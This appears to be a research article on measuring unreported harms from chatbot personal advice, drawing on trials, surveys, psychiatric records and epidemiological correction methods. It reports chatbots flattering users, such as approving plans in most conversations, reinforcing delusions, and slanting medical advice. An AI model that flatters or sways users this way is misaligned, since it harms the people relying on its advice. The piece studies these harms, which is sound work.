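A company that judged its chatbots by these markers could also mistake a safety improvement for an increase in harm. The researchers propose that chatbots could periodically check in with users to help them reflect. If a chatbot asked how a difficult message had gone, some users would express regret they would otherwise not have mentioned. The rate of detected harm might then rise even if the check-ins prevented many bad decisions, while a chatbot that discouraged complaints would seem safer.

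### Benefits also go unreported

Logs can miss benefits as well as harms, so it may seem unfair to search only for hidden harms. Someone might ask Claude about a changing mole, see a doctor on its advice, and have an early cancer removed, but never return to the conversation to say so. Someone else might decide not to send an angry message after Claude asks what they hope it will achieve, and have nothing to report because they avoided an argument.

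Researchers can count benefits only under many of the same conditions as harms. The person has to recognise that the chatbot helped, return to the conversation, and say so. Some benefits may be harder to detect than harms, because people seldom notice a disaster they avoided. Thanks are also ambiguous, since a user who writes "you've opened my eyes" may have learned something true or adopted a delusion.

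This objection is correct about the net effect of chatbots. Anthropic says AI's influence in personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases, but its study doesn't count benefits or measure their size. Even a perfect lower bound on harm wouldn't show whether chatbots improve people's decisions overall. If Claude led 6,400 people to act against their values that week, it might also have helped 100,000 people act on theirs, or only 1,000.

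Counting harms and benefits wouldn't settle the question either, because they vary in size. One person who leaves a good marriage may lose more than 100 people gain from slightly better emails. It also matters what people would have done without the chatbot, since they might have got the same advice, good or bad, from a friend or a book.

The hidden harms can still matter even if the objection is right. The person whose cancer was caught early and the person who lost their partner are usually different people, and the first person's gain does nothing for the second. A company may also be able to prevent some of the harm without losing the benefits, for example by having its chatbot ask what a user wants to say before it drafts a breakup message. To judge whether that change is worthwhile, the company would need to know how much harm the change prevents and how much useful help it takes away.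 The company could not learn this from the total effect of all its conversations.

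## What studies find when they follow people after the conversation

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined people who ask Claude what to do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or how to approach someone they like. It started with a random sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier identified about 38,000 of these (6%) as seeking personal guidance. Each user appears only once, so this figure is closer to a share of people than the rates Sharma and colleagues published are.

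The researchers graded Claude's replies and found flattery in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. In the transcripts, 22% of people mentioned another source of support, and some had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. But the researchers could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, whom people would otherwise have asked, or what they did next. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance.

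Other researchers have questioned people days or weeks after a chatbot conversation, or searched medical records for signs of what happened to them. People can follow a chatbot's advice without it changing how their lives go. In one trial, three-quarters of people said they had acted on a chatbot's advice, but a few weeks later they felt no better or worse on average than people who had talked to it about their hobbies.

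### Following advice, regretting it and being worse off

Suppose a chatbot advises someone to leave a secure job for a start-up, and they resign. A researcher who contacts them later could be interested in any of the following.

| Outcome | Example | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Following the advice | The person resigned, as the chatbot recommended | A report or record of what they did |
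| Regret | The person wishes they had stayed | Their own opinion, after enough time has passed |
| Being worse off | The person's life would have gone better without the conversation | A comparison with similar people who did not have the conversation |

Any of these can occur without the others. Someone may resign, enjoy the new job, and never learn that their old employer was about to offer them a better one. Someone else may regret resigning even though they would have lost the job a month later, when the employer closed. A person can also be worse off without following any advice, for example if a chatbot's false warning about a symptom causes them months of worry.

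Regret is a poor guide to the quality of advice when luck plays a large part. If the start-up had an 80% chance of success and the person was comfortable with the risk, joining may have been a sound decision. But if 100 people took the same risk, about 20 would see their company fail, and many of them would regret following the advice. If the chance of success were only 20%, about 20 people would still see their company succeed and might thank the chatbot for bad advice.

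Nobody can observe the same person's life both with and without the conversation. Researchers can instead randomly decide who talks to the chatbot, which makes the two groups similar on average. Suppose 500 people considering a career change use a chatbot and 500 don't, and six months later 120 people in the first group and 110 in the second are unhappy at work. The difference is only ten people, which could easily be chance, even if all 120 blame the chatbot.

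The comparison shows only the net effect, so benefits to some people can hide harm to others. If the chatbot made 40 people unhappy and saved 30 others from unhappiness, the difference would still be ten. Researchers need a comparison group to show that harm occurred, but they can't tell from it who was harmed.

Sharma and colleagues would also count it as actual harm if a person acted against their own values on a chatbot's advice, even if they ended up richer and happier. Most of the follow-up studies measure behaviour, mood or health, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether people's decisions were their own.

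### How often people act on the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial with the hobby conversations, which comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies and interests. The researchers questioned about 95% of all participants again two to three weeks later.

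In the groups that discussed a personal problem, 75.6% of people said they had followed the chatbot's advice. They were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with minor ones. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%.

These figures make it hard to assume that people who stop writing after a conversation did nothing with the advice. But they don't show that the chatbot caused three-quarters of people to act as they did. Someone who already planned to call their sister could truthfully report following advice to call her. Someone who received several suggestions might answer yes after trying only the easiest. In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, which suggests that participants answered yes readily.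 The researchers relied on participants' own reports and did not verify them.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) observed a decision directly. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some people first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The experiment had 572 participants, including the human advisors.

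| Advisor | Average donation |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

The differences were not statistically significant, although people found the chatbot much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisors. This is weak evidence that the chatbot had no effect. The published statistics imply a 95% interval from about £10 less to £1 more with the chatbot than with no advice, so a fairly large drop in generosity is still possible.

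The chatbot may have had little effect on people's decisions because it adapted its advice to the people it was advising. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested giving an average of £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. It also approved of what people planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors.

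Averages can also hide large individual changes. Two people reduced their planned donations by £96 and £73 after talking to the chatbot. Three people who talked to a human advisor also changed theirs by more than £50, and two of those changes were reductions. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether any of the five made a worse decision.

Participants decided straight after a conversation of about four minutes, so the experiment misses people whose minds change slowly. The researchers also chose the question that participants discussed. Someone who has spent weeks wondering whether to leave a partner may respond to advice very differently.

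### Asking people about regret

Akbulut and colleagues followed people for longer and asked about regret directly. Their 992 participants discussed their personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations with one group, used another group's answers to a long questionnaire, and had no personal information about the rest. People in all three groups became more willing to take its advice as the days passed. At the end, those with a personalised chatbot reported no more regret about what they had shared or decided than those without one.

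Five days is a short time to come to regret advice about setting boundaries or repairing a friendship, since many participants would not yet have acted on it. Every group used a chatbot, so comparing the groups could not show whether talking to a chatbot in itself causes regret. Another 108 people completed the first day but not all five, and they may include some of those who liked the advice least.

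The same study found a possible effect that people would be unlikely to regret. By the end, participants in two of the three groups, all but the one whose chatbot used the questionnaire, reported being less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The researchers attribute several of the changes over the week to repeated use of the chatbot. That is plausible, but the study had no group that used no chatbot, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions repeatedly.

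Interviews can uncover regret about things that happened much earlier, without users having to return to the old conversation. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 users over one week in December 2025. One user in South Korea had talked to Claude instead of a friend when the friendship became strained, and said, "That's how I lost that friend." Another, in the United States, said Claude had reinforced an inaccurate view of problems in the family.

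In these interviews, 37% of people raised AI's unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, including 29% who had seen the problem themselves. Another 22% raised better decisions as a benefit, and 19% had experienced it. The 29% isn't comparable to the rates of actual harm from the logs, which are all far lower, because it covers people's entire experience with AI, including products other than Claude. It also includes errors such as made-up citations that may have wasted only an afternoon of someone's time. Many people who have seen a chatbot make mistakes have also avoided acting on those mistakes.

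The interviews left out people who had given up on Claude, because the respondents were active users who had found enough value to continue. Respondents also couldn't identify false beliefs they still held. The interviewer asked about hopes before concerns, which may have encouraged positive answers. To find the regrets of people who leave without complaining, described earlier, a company would also need to interview former users.

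### Comparing people who had the advice with people who did not

Luettgau and colleagues also measured their participants' well-being. People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. Those who followed the chatbot's advice reported a larger improvement in well-being than those who didn't. The same was true in the hobby group, so the larger improvement may reflect the kind of person who follows advice rather than the advice about personal problems.

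The comparison group matters even more for the people whose mental health got worse. In every group, including people who had talked about gardening or football, about 6% to 8% of participants moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety on short questionnaires. Without the comparison group, the researchers would have found roughly 140 people who got worse on a given questionnaire after receiving personal advice, and some of them might have had a convincing story about how the chatbot contributed.

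This result doesn't rule out a small increase in harm. If the nine groups in the trial were of similar size, the hobby group had only about 240 people at follow-up, about 17 of whom got worse. The comparison then has a margin of error of more than three percentage points, so the advice could have harmed an extra two people in every hundred without the researchers detecting it.

The researchers also blocked harmful advice before participants could see it. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. Akbulut and colleagues noticed during a pilot that the chatbot was making conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions before the main study. These precautions were responsible, but they made the chatbots in the trials safer than the ones people use at home. The trials also leave out long conversations during a crisis,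 which account for some of the most serious known cases.

Both groups in the UK trial talked to a chatbot, so the results don't show how people would have fared without one. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup? (2026)* compares a chatbot conversation with a survey on its own. The chatbot encouraged people to reconsider their beliefs about a breakup, and the study reports a reduction in distress that was still present seven days later. Of the people who used the chatbot, 61.7% reported a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of those who only completed the survey. This is evidence of a benefit that might never appear in a log. But a measure of distress can't show whether people understood the breakup better or adopted a comforting false belief.

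*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long experiment with more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a public hospital in China. The researchers randomly offered some patients a chatbot to use before their appointment, then linked the conversation logs to the hospital's records. The chatbot attached a warning to about 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation about 95% of the time. The researchers think this slant reflects developers' fear of legal liability.

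| Outcome | Rate without the chatbot | Change among patients offered it | Estimated change among patients who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Had a diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |

Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it. If the offer made no difference to the rest, the entire 4.6-point change came from users, and the effect on them was about 27 percentage points (4.6 / 0.17). The effects were concentrated among patients whose doctors described themselves as open to patients' input.

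Almost no patient could have reported this effect. Someone who goes home without antibiotics doesn't know that the doctor would have prescribed them if the chatbot had not warned about side effects. The doctor may not know that the chatbot influenced the consultation either. The researchers could detect the effect only because they knew how often the same doctors prescribed medicine to similar patients without the chatbot.

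Even this experiment doesn't show whether the patients were worse off. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics unnecessarily, so fewer prescriptions could be an improvement, but some patients may have gone without medicine they needed. Patients offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse health in the short term, but they draw no conclusion about the overall effect on welfare. In the following months, the increase in testing partly persisted, while the reduction in prescriptions faded.

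The hospital's records also give researchers a reason to be careful with self-reports. In a survey, patients offered the chatbot said they were less inclined to follow medical advice, although the estimates were imprecise. But the records show that they were about as likely as other patients to buy their medicine and complete their tests.

### People who never reach the doctor

Every patient in the hospital experiment had already made an appointment, so the experiment could not include people who stay at home because a chatbot reassures them. That may be one of the more dangerous ways for medical advice to go wrong. In a survey of 2,093 UK adults in March 2026, King's College London found that 15% had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another health service. A US poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, also found that some people who had used AI for health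 advice did not follow up with a doctor, and that this was more common among younger adults.

These surveys measure what people did, and many of those who stayed at home may have been right to. Someone with a mild cold usually doesn't need a doctor, but skipping the visit could delay a cancer diagnosis by months. A person with early cancer may not yet know that anything is wrong when surveyed, and the surveys are likely to miss people who have since died or become very ill.

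According to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (2026), a Canadian Medical Association survey of 5,000 people in November 2025 found that those who followed health advice from AI were five times as likely to experience harm as those who did not. Global News describes the result more cautiously, reporting that those who followed the advice were five times as likely to say they had experienced an adverse reaction or a negative effect on their health as a result.

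The survey did not randomly assign people to follow AI advice, and people who are ill have more reason to look for it. Suppose that 20% of people with a serious illness and 1% of everyone else suffer a setback in a given year, whether or not they follow AI advice. If 40% of those who follow AI advice are seriously ill, compared with 4% of other people, then 8.6% of the first group and about 1.8% of the second will have a setback. The first group would have setbacks at nearly five times the rate of the second even though the advice had no effect.

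The survey question may also have produced some of the difference. If it asked about harm resulting from advice, people who hadn't followed any advice had little opportunity to report harm. The result still suggests that some people believe they were harmed, which they may never have told a chatbot, but it doesn't show that AI advice made Canadians' health five times worse.

Doctors see some of the people who don't realise they were misled. McGill University's *Expert* (2026) cites another survey by the same association, in which 97% of doctors reported intervening after a patient followed false or misleading health information from the internet, including from AI. CP24 (2026) reports that 645 doctors took part in April 2026. The figure is a share of doctors, not patients, and a doctor could answer yes after seeing one such patient. It also combines AI with other online sources and includes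 cases where the doctor prevented the harm.

### Chatbots in psychiatric records

Case notes can record harm that the patient would deny, because someone else writes them. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, a group led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in Danish psychiatric services for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". PsyPost reports that the search, which allowed for misspellings, found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and discussed any disagreements. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often worsened delusions, in 11 cases.

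The 38 cases amount to about seven per 10,000 patients, but this is not the risk of using a chatbot, because the 54,000 patients include an unknown number who never used one. Among the 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbots, the rate is 30%. That is probably too high an estimate of the risk, because staff have more reason to mention a chatbot when it appears to be causing trouble.

Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" because the search could find one only if the patient had mentioned the chatbot and a member of staff had thought it worth recording. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, adds that some patients disclose using one but not what they tell it. The notes then lack the part of the conversation that might explain the delusion.

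The group also stresses that its study does not prove chatbots caused the harm. A person whose psychosis is getting worse may talk to a chatbot more because they are sleeping badly and avoiding their family. The number of relevant notes increased over time, but Østergaard thinks part of the increase came from greater staff awareness. Some patients also seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

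*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* covers records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes were related to AI. They judged that conversations with AI played a harmful part in the psychosis of 28 patients. Another 17 had neutral interactions, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it. Counting all 73 as cases of harm, without reading the notes closely, would have more than doubled the researchers' figure.

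The researchers classified the AI as an "amplifier" in about 64% of the 28 harmful cases, and they conclude that it most often made an existing condition worse. About 61% of the patients were having their first psychotic episode. This is worrying, although it could partly be because doctors ask more about recent events when someone becomes psychotic for the first time.

Both studies are about severe mental illness. They miss people who recover without treatment or never seek it, and they are unlikely to find ordinary bad decisions. Someone who loses a good relationship after sending a message a chatbot wrote will usually not see a psychiatrist, and if they do, the notes may mention only the breakup.

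### Neither a large nor a small hidden total

Someone could argue that there is a large hidden total of harm because people readily follow advice. In Anthropic's guidance study, Claude flattered the user in 9% of 38,000 conversations, or about 3,400. If three-quarters of those users acted on what it said, as in the UK trial, that would be about 2,550 people, or 40 per 10,000 users in the sample. Sharma and colleagues found actualized action distortion in only 1.8 conversations per 10,000.

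But the studies don't show how many of those 2,550 people would have been better off without the advice. If it was 1%, the rate would be about 0.4 per 10,000 users, and if it was 20%, about 8 per 10,000. Neither percentage is obviously wrong, because flattering advice might usually support something harmless that the person was going to do anyway, or it might often remove their last doubt before a serious mistake.

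The trials that found no lasting harm on average are much too small to support the argument that the total hidden harm is small. Suppose that 7% of people would become depressed or anxious anyway, and that a chatbot's advice raises this to 7.1%. That would be one extra case per 1,000 people, several times the rates of actual harm in the Claude logs. Researchers would need about a million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

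Larger trials of the same kind could still miss the harm. In the worst known cases, people who were already distressed or becoming delusional talked with a chatbot for weeks, and researchers can't ethically assign people to that. The case notes suggest that such harm occurs, but they don't show how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm.

The follow-up studies therefore support neither a large hidden total nor a small one.

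## How the missing share could be estimated

The follow-up studies don't report what share of the people who regretted a chatbot's advice said so in the chat. Researchers need that share to estimate the total number of people who regretted the advice from the number detected in the logs.

The earlier estimates of this share multiplied mostly invented values for six steps. Researchers could replace several of those values with one measurement by asking people what happened and then checking their logs.

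### A survey linked to the logs

Suppose 1,000 Claude users agree to answer questions and to let researchers check their conversations for markers of actual harm. Some months later, 60 of them say they regret something they did on Claude's advice. The researchers find markers in the logs of four of those 60. The method's sensitivity is therefore 4/60, or 6.7%, and the roughly 270 detected cases of action distortion would imply about 4,050 real ones (270 ÷ (4/60)).

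These survey numbers are invented, but in this example the estimate depends heavily on a few people. If only two of the 60 people had left markers, rather than four, the estimate would have doubled. A survey ten times as large would narrow the range considerably.

| Users surveyed | Report a regretted action | Left a detected marker | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Implied cases (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
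| 1,000 | 60 | 4 | 6.7% (2.6% to 16%) | 4,050 (1,700 to 10,300) |
| 10,000 | 600 | 40 | 6.7% (4.9% to 9.0%) | 4,050 (3,000 to 5,500) |

If only 0.6% of users had such a regret, researchers would need 10,000 people to find the 60 cases in the first row.

The survey counts people and the Claude study counts conversations, so researchers need to check that their rates are consistent. Four markers per 1,000 users match the study's rate of 0.18 per 1,000 conversations only if the average user had about 22 conversations in the period the survey covers. If the average was only five, the volunteers would have left markers more than four times as often per conversation as other users, and the sensitivity measured among them might not apply to everyone else.

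Like any survey about regret, this one also misses people who never realise that anything went wrong, so the 6.7% is the share of *recognised* regrets that leave a marker. If only half of the affected users recognise the harm, the true sensitivity is about 3.3% and the total is about 8,100. For false beliefs, researchers could improve the estimate by asking people what they now believe about something checkable, such as whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol.

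### Who answers and what they remember

People who complain to a chatbot are probably more willing to answer a survey than people who say nothing. If five of 100 affected users left a marker, the true sensitivity would be 5%. If 80% of those five answered the survey but only 40% of the other 95 did, researchers would hear from four people with markers and 38 without. They would calculate a sensitivity of 9.5% and estimate about 2,800 cases instead of 5,400.

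Inviting only current users would cause a similar error, because it would leave out people who quit after bad advice without saying why. The company could email former users, although many would ignore a message about a product they had stopped using.

The estimate of 4,050 depends on sensitivity, the share of people with regrets who left a marker. If everyone with a regret were twice as likely to answer, the survey would overstate how common regret is, but it could still give the right sensitivity. The estimate will be off if that share differs between people with regrets who answer and those who don't.

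Memory can also distort the share. Someone who typed "you made me do it" is likely to remember the episode, while someone who briefly regretted a text message may have forgotten it by the time of the survey. If most forgotten cases have no markers, sensitivity will look too high.

Crime researchers have measured this kind of forgetting. In a US government test in San Jose in the early 1970s, interviewers visited victims named in police files and asked whether they had been victims of crime. They mentioned about nine in ten of the burglaries but only about half of the assaults. Chatbot researchers could similarly ask users who had left a clear marker of regret about their regrets, without mentioning the marker. This would show how often people forget or conceal a regret they once expressed, though it might understate how often they forget regrets they never put into words.

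People also misdate events, typically recalling them as more recent than they were. The US National Crime Victimization Survey interviews the same households every six months, and for decades it used the first interview only to establish which crimes had already happened. A chatbot survey has an advantage because the logs show when the chatbot gave the advice and whether it recommended the action the person blames on it.

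Asking people about regret may lead them to reinterpret a decision they had been comfortable with, or to go back to the old conversation and complain, which would add a marker to the logs. Researchers can avoid these extra markers by checking the logs before they send the survey. To see how readily people report regret, they could ask a random half of participants about advice from friends instead, but this would not show which regrets about chatbots are genuine.

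### Correcting for false positives

Dividing by sensitivity works only if every detection is real. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave a correction for both missed cases and false positives in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease. Their formula uses *specificity*, the share of harmless cases that the method correctly leaves out:

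true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Since 1 minus specificity is the false-positive rate, the formula can also be written as:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The numerator subtracts the flags we would expect even if no conversation were harmful. The denominator is the probability that a harmful conversation is flagged minus the probability that a harmless one is flagged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to language models used as graders and estimates their error rates from a calibration set, which is a set of examples with known answers.

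With a sensitivity of 6.7%, the estimate for action distortion depends heavily on very small false-positive rates.

| False positives per 10,000 harmless conversations | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,050 |
| 0.5 | 2,900 |
| 1 | 1,800 |
| 2 | Less than zero |

A negative estimate means that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. Ausvet, which runs an online calculator for the formula, marks such results as inconsistent with the assumptions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero instead. A language model judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers made similar points, and it wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar test pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The researchers therefore treated any observed rate below 3.2% as zero. This is reasonable for their purpose, but a zero obtained this way shows only that false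 positives could account for every detection.

For something as rare as actualized action distortion, reading the detections would be easier than measuring a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. If people read 100 of the 270 detections and judged 80 to be real, about 216 of the 270 would be real. Dividing 216 by 6.7% gives an estimate of about 3,200 cases.

The formula is also unstable when the method barely distinguishes harmful conversations from harmless ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking Youden's *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) before trusting a corrected figure. *J* is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless conversations equally often. The formula divides by *J*, so a smaller *J* magnifies errors in the inputs. In the invented survey, *J* is at most 0.067, and an error of one false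 positive per 10,000 conversations changes the estimated true rate by about 15 per 10,000.

Error rates measured in one setting may also be wrong in another. Fiedler had a language model grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The grader's *J* was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using the same correction for both can make the worse model appear better. A sensitivity measured among Claude users in December 2025 should therefore be checked again before it is applied to ChatGPT users, or to Claude users a year later.

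No correction can recover a total from a count of zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review found 23 distinct defects. The check failed a conversation only when the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so most of these defects could not have triggered it. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives zero or less when the observed rate is zero, whatever the check's sensitivity.

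The count for value judgment distortion has the same problem. Even if a survey showed that the rule detects 1% of cases, dividing zero by 1% would still give zero. Researchers would have to estimate the rate from the survey alone. If ten of 1,000 users said that Claude had talked them into a moral view they now reject, the estimate would be 1% of users.

### Two overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of the lake's fish. *Capture-recapture* applies the same reasoning to two incomplete lists of people:

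estimated total = people on list A × people on list B / people on both lists

Suppose a company finds 200 people in its logs who regret following the chatbot's advice, and 150 in emails to its support staff. Thirty people are on both lists, so the logs contain 20% of the people who emailed. If the logs also contain 20% of everyone else affected, the total is 1,000 (200 × 150 / 30). The linked survey uses the same arithmetic, since 270 × 60 / 4 is also 4,050, but it includes people who have not come forward.

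The method assumes that people on one list are no more likely than anyone else to be on the other. This is unlikely to hold for two lists of complaints. Suppose 1,000 people are affected, 200 of them outspoken and 800 quiet. Each outspoken person has a 50% chance of appearing on each list, and each quiet person has a 5% chance.

| | Outspoken | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
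| On list A | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| On list B | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| On both | 50 | 2 | 52 |

The estimate is 140 × 140 / 52, or about 377, although the true number is 1,000. The overlap consists mostly of the same outspoken people, and its size makes the lists look more complete than they are. The estimate is still closer to the true number than a count of the 228 people on the two lists, so it can still be useful as a cautious estimate if the lists contain few false cases.

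Other errors make the estimate too high. A person who has emailed the support team may see no reason to complain to the chatbot as well, which reduces the overlap. Failing to recognise that two records belong to the same person has the same effect, and is likely if the company has removed names from one list. In the first example, missing half of the 30 matches would double the estimate to 2,000.

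Zhang and colleagues' study provides real numbers for a similar calculation. Two people independently read 80 of the ordering conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, including eight that both flagged. The formula gives an estimate of about 17 conversations with defects, only one more than the 16 they found between them. But both readers would tend to notice obvious mistakes and miss subtle ones, so there may well have been more. Their agreement is even weaker evidence about harms that happened outside the conversations, where neither reader could see them.

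A third list can reveal some of this dependence. Researchers might add case notes from a clinic, for example, and check whether people on both complaint lists are especially likely to appear in the notes too. But people who still think the chatbot was right, and whose harm nobody else has noticed, won't appear on any list.

### How other fields measured their gaps

Regulators collect voluntary reports of drug side effects from doctors and patients, and these reports miss most cases. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, reviews attempts to measure how many they miss. The studies typically compared voluntary reports with cases found by more intensive methods, such as monitoring every patient on a ward. According to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, the review covered 37 studies from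 12 countries. The median estimate was that 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

Researchers would need to multiply the count by about 5.6 if 82% of cases are missing, but by 50 if 98% are missing. The median of 94% gives a multiplier of about 17. This is close to the 15 implied by the invented chatbot survey, but only by coincidence, so it doesn't support the survey's numbers.

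Serious cases are not reliably reported either. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, a median of 85% of cases still went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4% of those episodes had been reported to the national monitoring programme. By contrast, staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of the severe skin reactions among 81 patients.

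A single multiplier can be badly wrong for part of the count. *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions* compares the two approaches for cancer drugs in Chinese hospital care.

| Severity of side effect | Found by active monitoring | Found by voluntary reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 95 | 15 | 6.3 |
| Moderate | 45 | 20 | 2.3 |
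| Severe | 20 | 15 | 1.3 |
| All | 160 | 50 | 3.2 |

Multiplying the 15 severe reports by the overall ratio would give 48 severe cases, more than twice as many as active monitoring found. Chatbot researchers would similarly need separate multipliers for minor harms, such as an awkward text message, and severe ones, such as a divorce. It isn't clear which multiplier would be larger, because people are more likely to mention a severe harm, but it may happen long after the chat ends.

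Multipliers also go out of date. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* describes how reports to the European database increased, apparently because new rules from 2012 led patients and other non-professionals to report more non-serious side effects. A multiplier measured before the change would have overstated the total afterwards. A similar error could occur if a chatbot began asking users how its advice had worked out.

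Crime statisticians interview a random sample of the public so that they don't have to depend on reports to the police. In the US survey for 2022, victims said the police had learned of about 42% of violent crimes and 32% of property crimes. The share was around 80% for car theft, probably in part because insurers usually require a police report. Chatbot users seldom have a similar reason to report regret.

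This survey is the closest model for a chatbot survey because it relies on people's own accounts and asks those who never complained. It can't interview murder victims and doesn't cover people living on the street. Similarly, a chatbot survey couldn't reach users who have died and might not reach those in the worst crises. It could also miss harm that users don't recognize, whereas most people know when someone has robbed them.

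Researchers estimate uncounted cases of foodborne illness by measuring the steps between falling ill and appearing in the statistics. In 2011, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that each laboratory-confirmed *Salmonella* infection represented about 29 infections in total. The other infected people had not seen a doctor, had not given a stool sample, or had been missed by the laboratory. The CDC applied this multiplier to about 42,000 confirmed cases a year, removed infections caught abroad or from sources other than food, and arrived at roughly one million illnesses. The multiplier for *Listeria*, which more often puts people in hospital, was about two.

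Chatbot researchers could measure their steps in the same way. In a survey, they could ask people with regrets whether they went back to the conversation, whether they said anything, and whether they blamed the chatbot. The results would show at which steps cases go missing, even if the sample were too small for a precise total.

A laboratory test can confirm an infection in someone who blames their symptoms on stress, and doctors monitoring a ward can find a side effect that the patient hasn't noticed. Researchers studying chatbots have no equivalent test for whether a decision was at odds with a person's values. They do have a better record of exposure, because chat logs show what was said, while few people with food poisoning have a record of what they ate.

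### How long the evidence lasts

Sharma and colleagues propose interviews, analysis of several conversations by the same user, randomised trials and real-time monitoring. Comparing what people say later with their earlier conversations is possible only if those conversations are still stored at that point. Anthropic sets out its rules on storing and using data in *How long do you store my data?*, *Updates to our consumer terms* and *Is my data used for model training?*.

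| Type of Claude conversation | What Anthropic does with it |
|---|---|
| User does not allow training | Applies a 30-day retention period |
| User allows training | May keep it for up to five years without identifying details |
| User deletes it | Removes it from storage systems within 30 days |
| User rates it | Keeps it for up to five years and separates it from the user's ID |

There are exceptions, for example for legal disputes and conversations flagged as breaking the rules.

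If regret follows the exponential delays used earlier and takes 30 days on average, more than a third of regrets would begin after a 30-day period had ended. People who delete an embarrassing conversation may also be the ones who regret it most. Researchers would therefore have to get consent before the advice, or at least soon after it, and save the log or the result of the marker check. Recruiting people in advance makes the sample less typical, because participants know someone may look at their conversations.

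Keeping everyone's logs longer would make the research easier, but it would also leave more confessions, diagnoses and family arguments for someone to steal or a court to demand. It seems better to keep logs longer only for people who have agreed to take part. A company could also run the marker check before deleting a log and keep only the yes-or-no result, although nobody could verify the result afterward.

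### Linking conversations and asking users

Researchers could link each user's conversations over time to find regret that the user expresses in a new chat, though this would miss most of the regret that users express elsewhere. They could then measure how often people who complain do so in the original conversation.

Linking a user's conversations poses a considerable privacy risk. One conversation about a breakup may not identify anyone, but a year of conversations could reveal a person's job, town, illness and children. Anthropic does not combine ratings with a user's other conversations, so the rated conversations, which are the easiest for researchers to read, can't be linked in this way under its current rules.

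A check-in by the chatbot would reach more people. Suppose a company randomly selects half of 200,000 advice conversations and has the chatbot ask those users a week later how things went. In the half without a check-in, 18 users express regret about something they did on the chatbot's advice, and in the other half, 120 do. If the answers are genuine, ordinary logs capture at most 15% of the regrets (18 of 120). The real share would be lower, because some users would ignore the question and others would have stopped using the chatbot.

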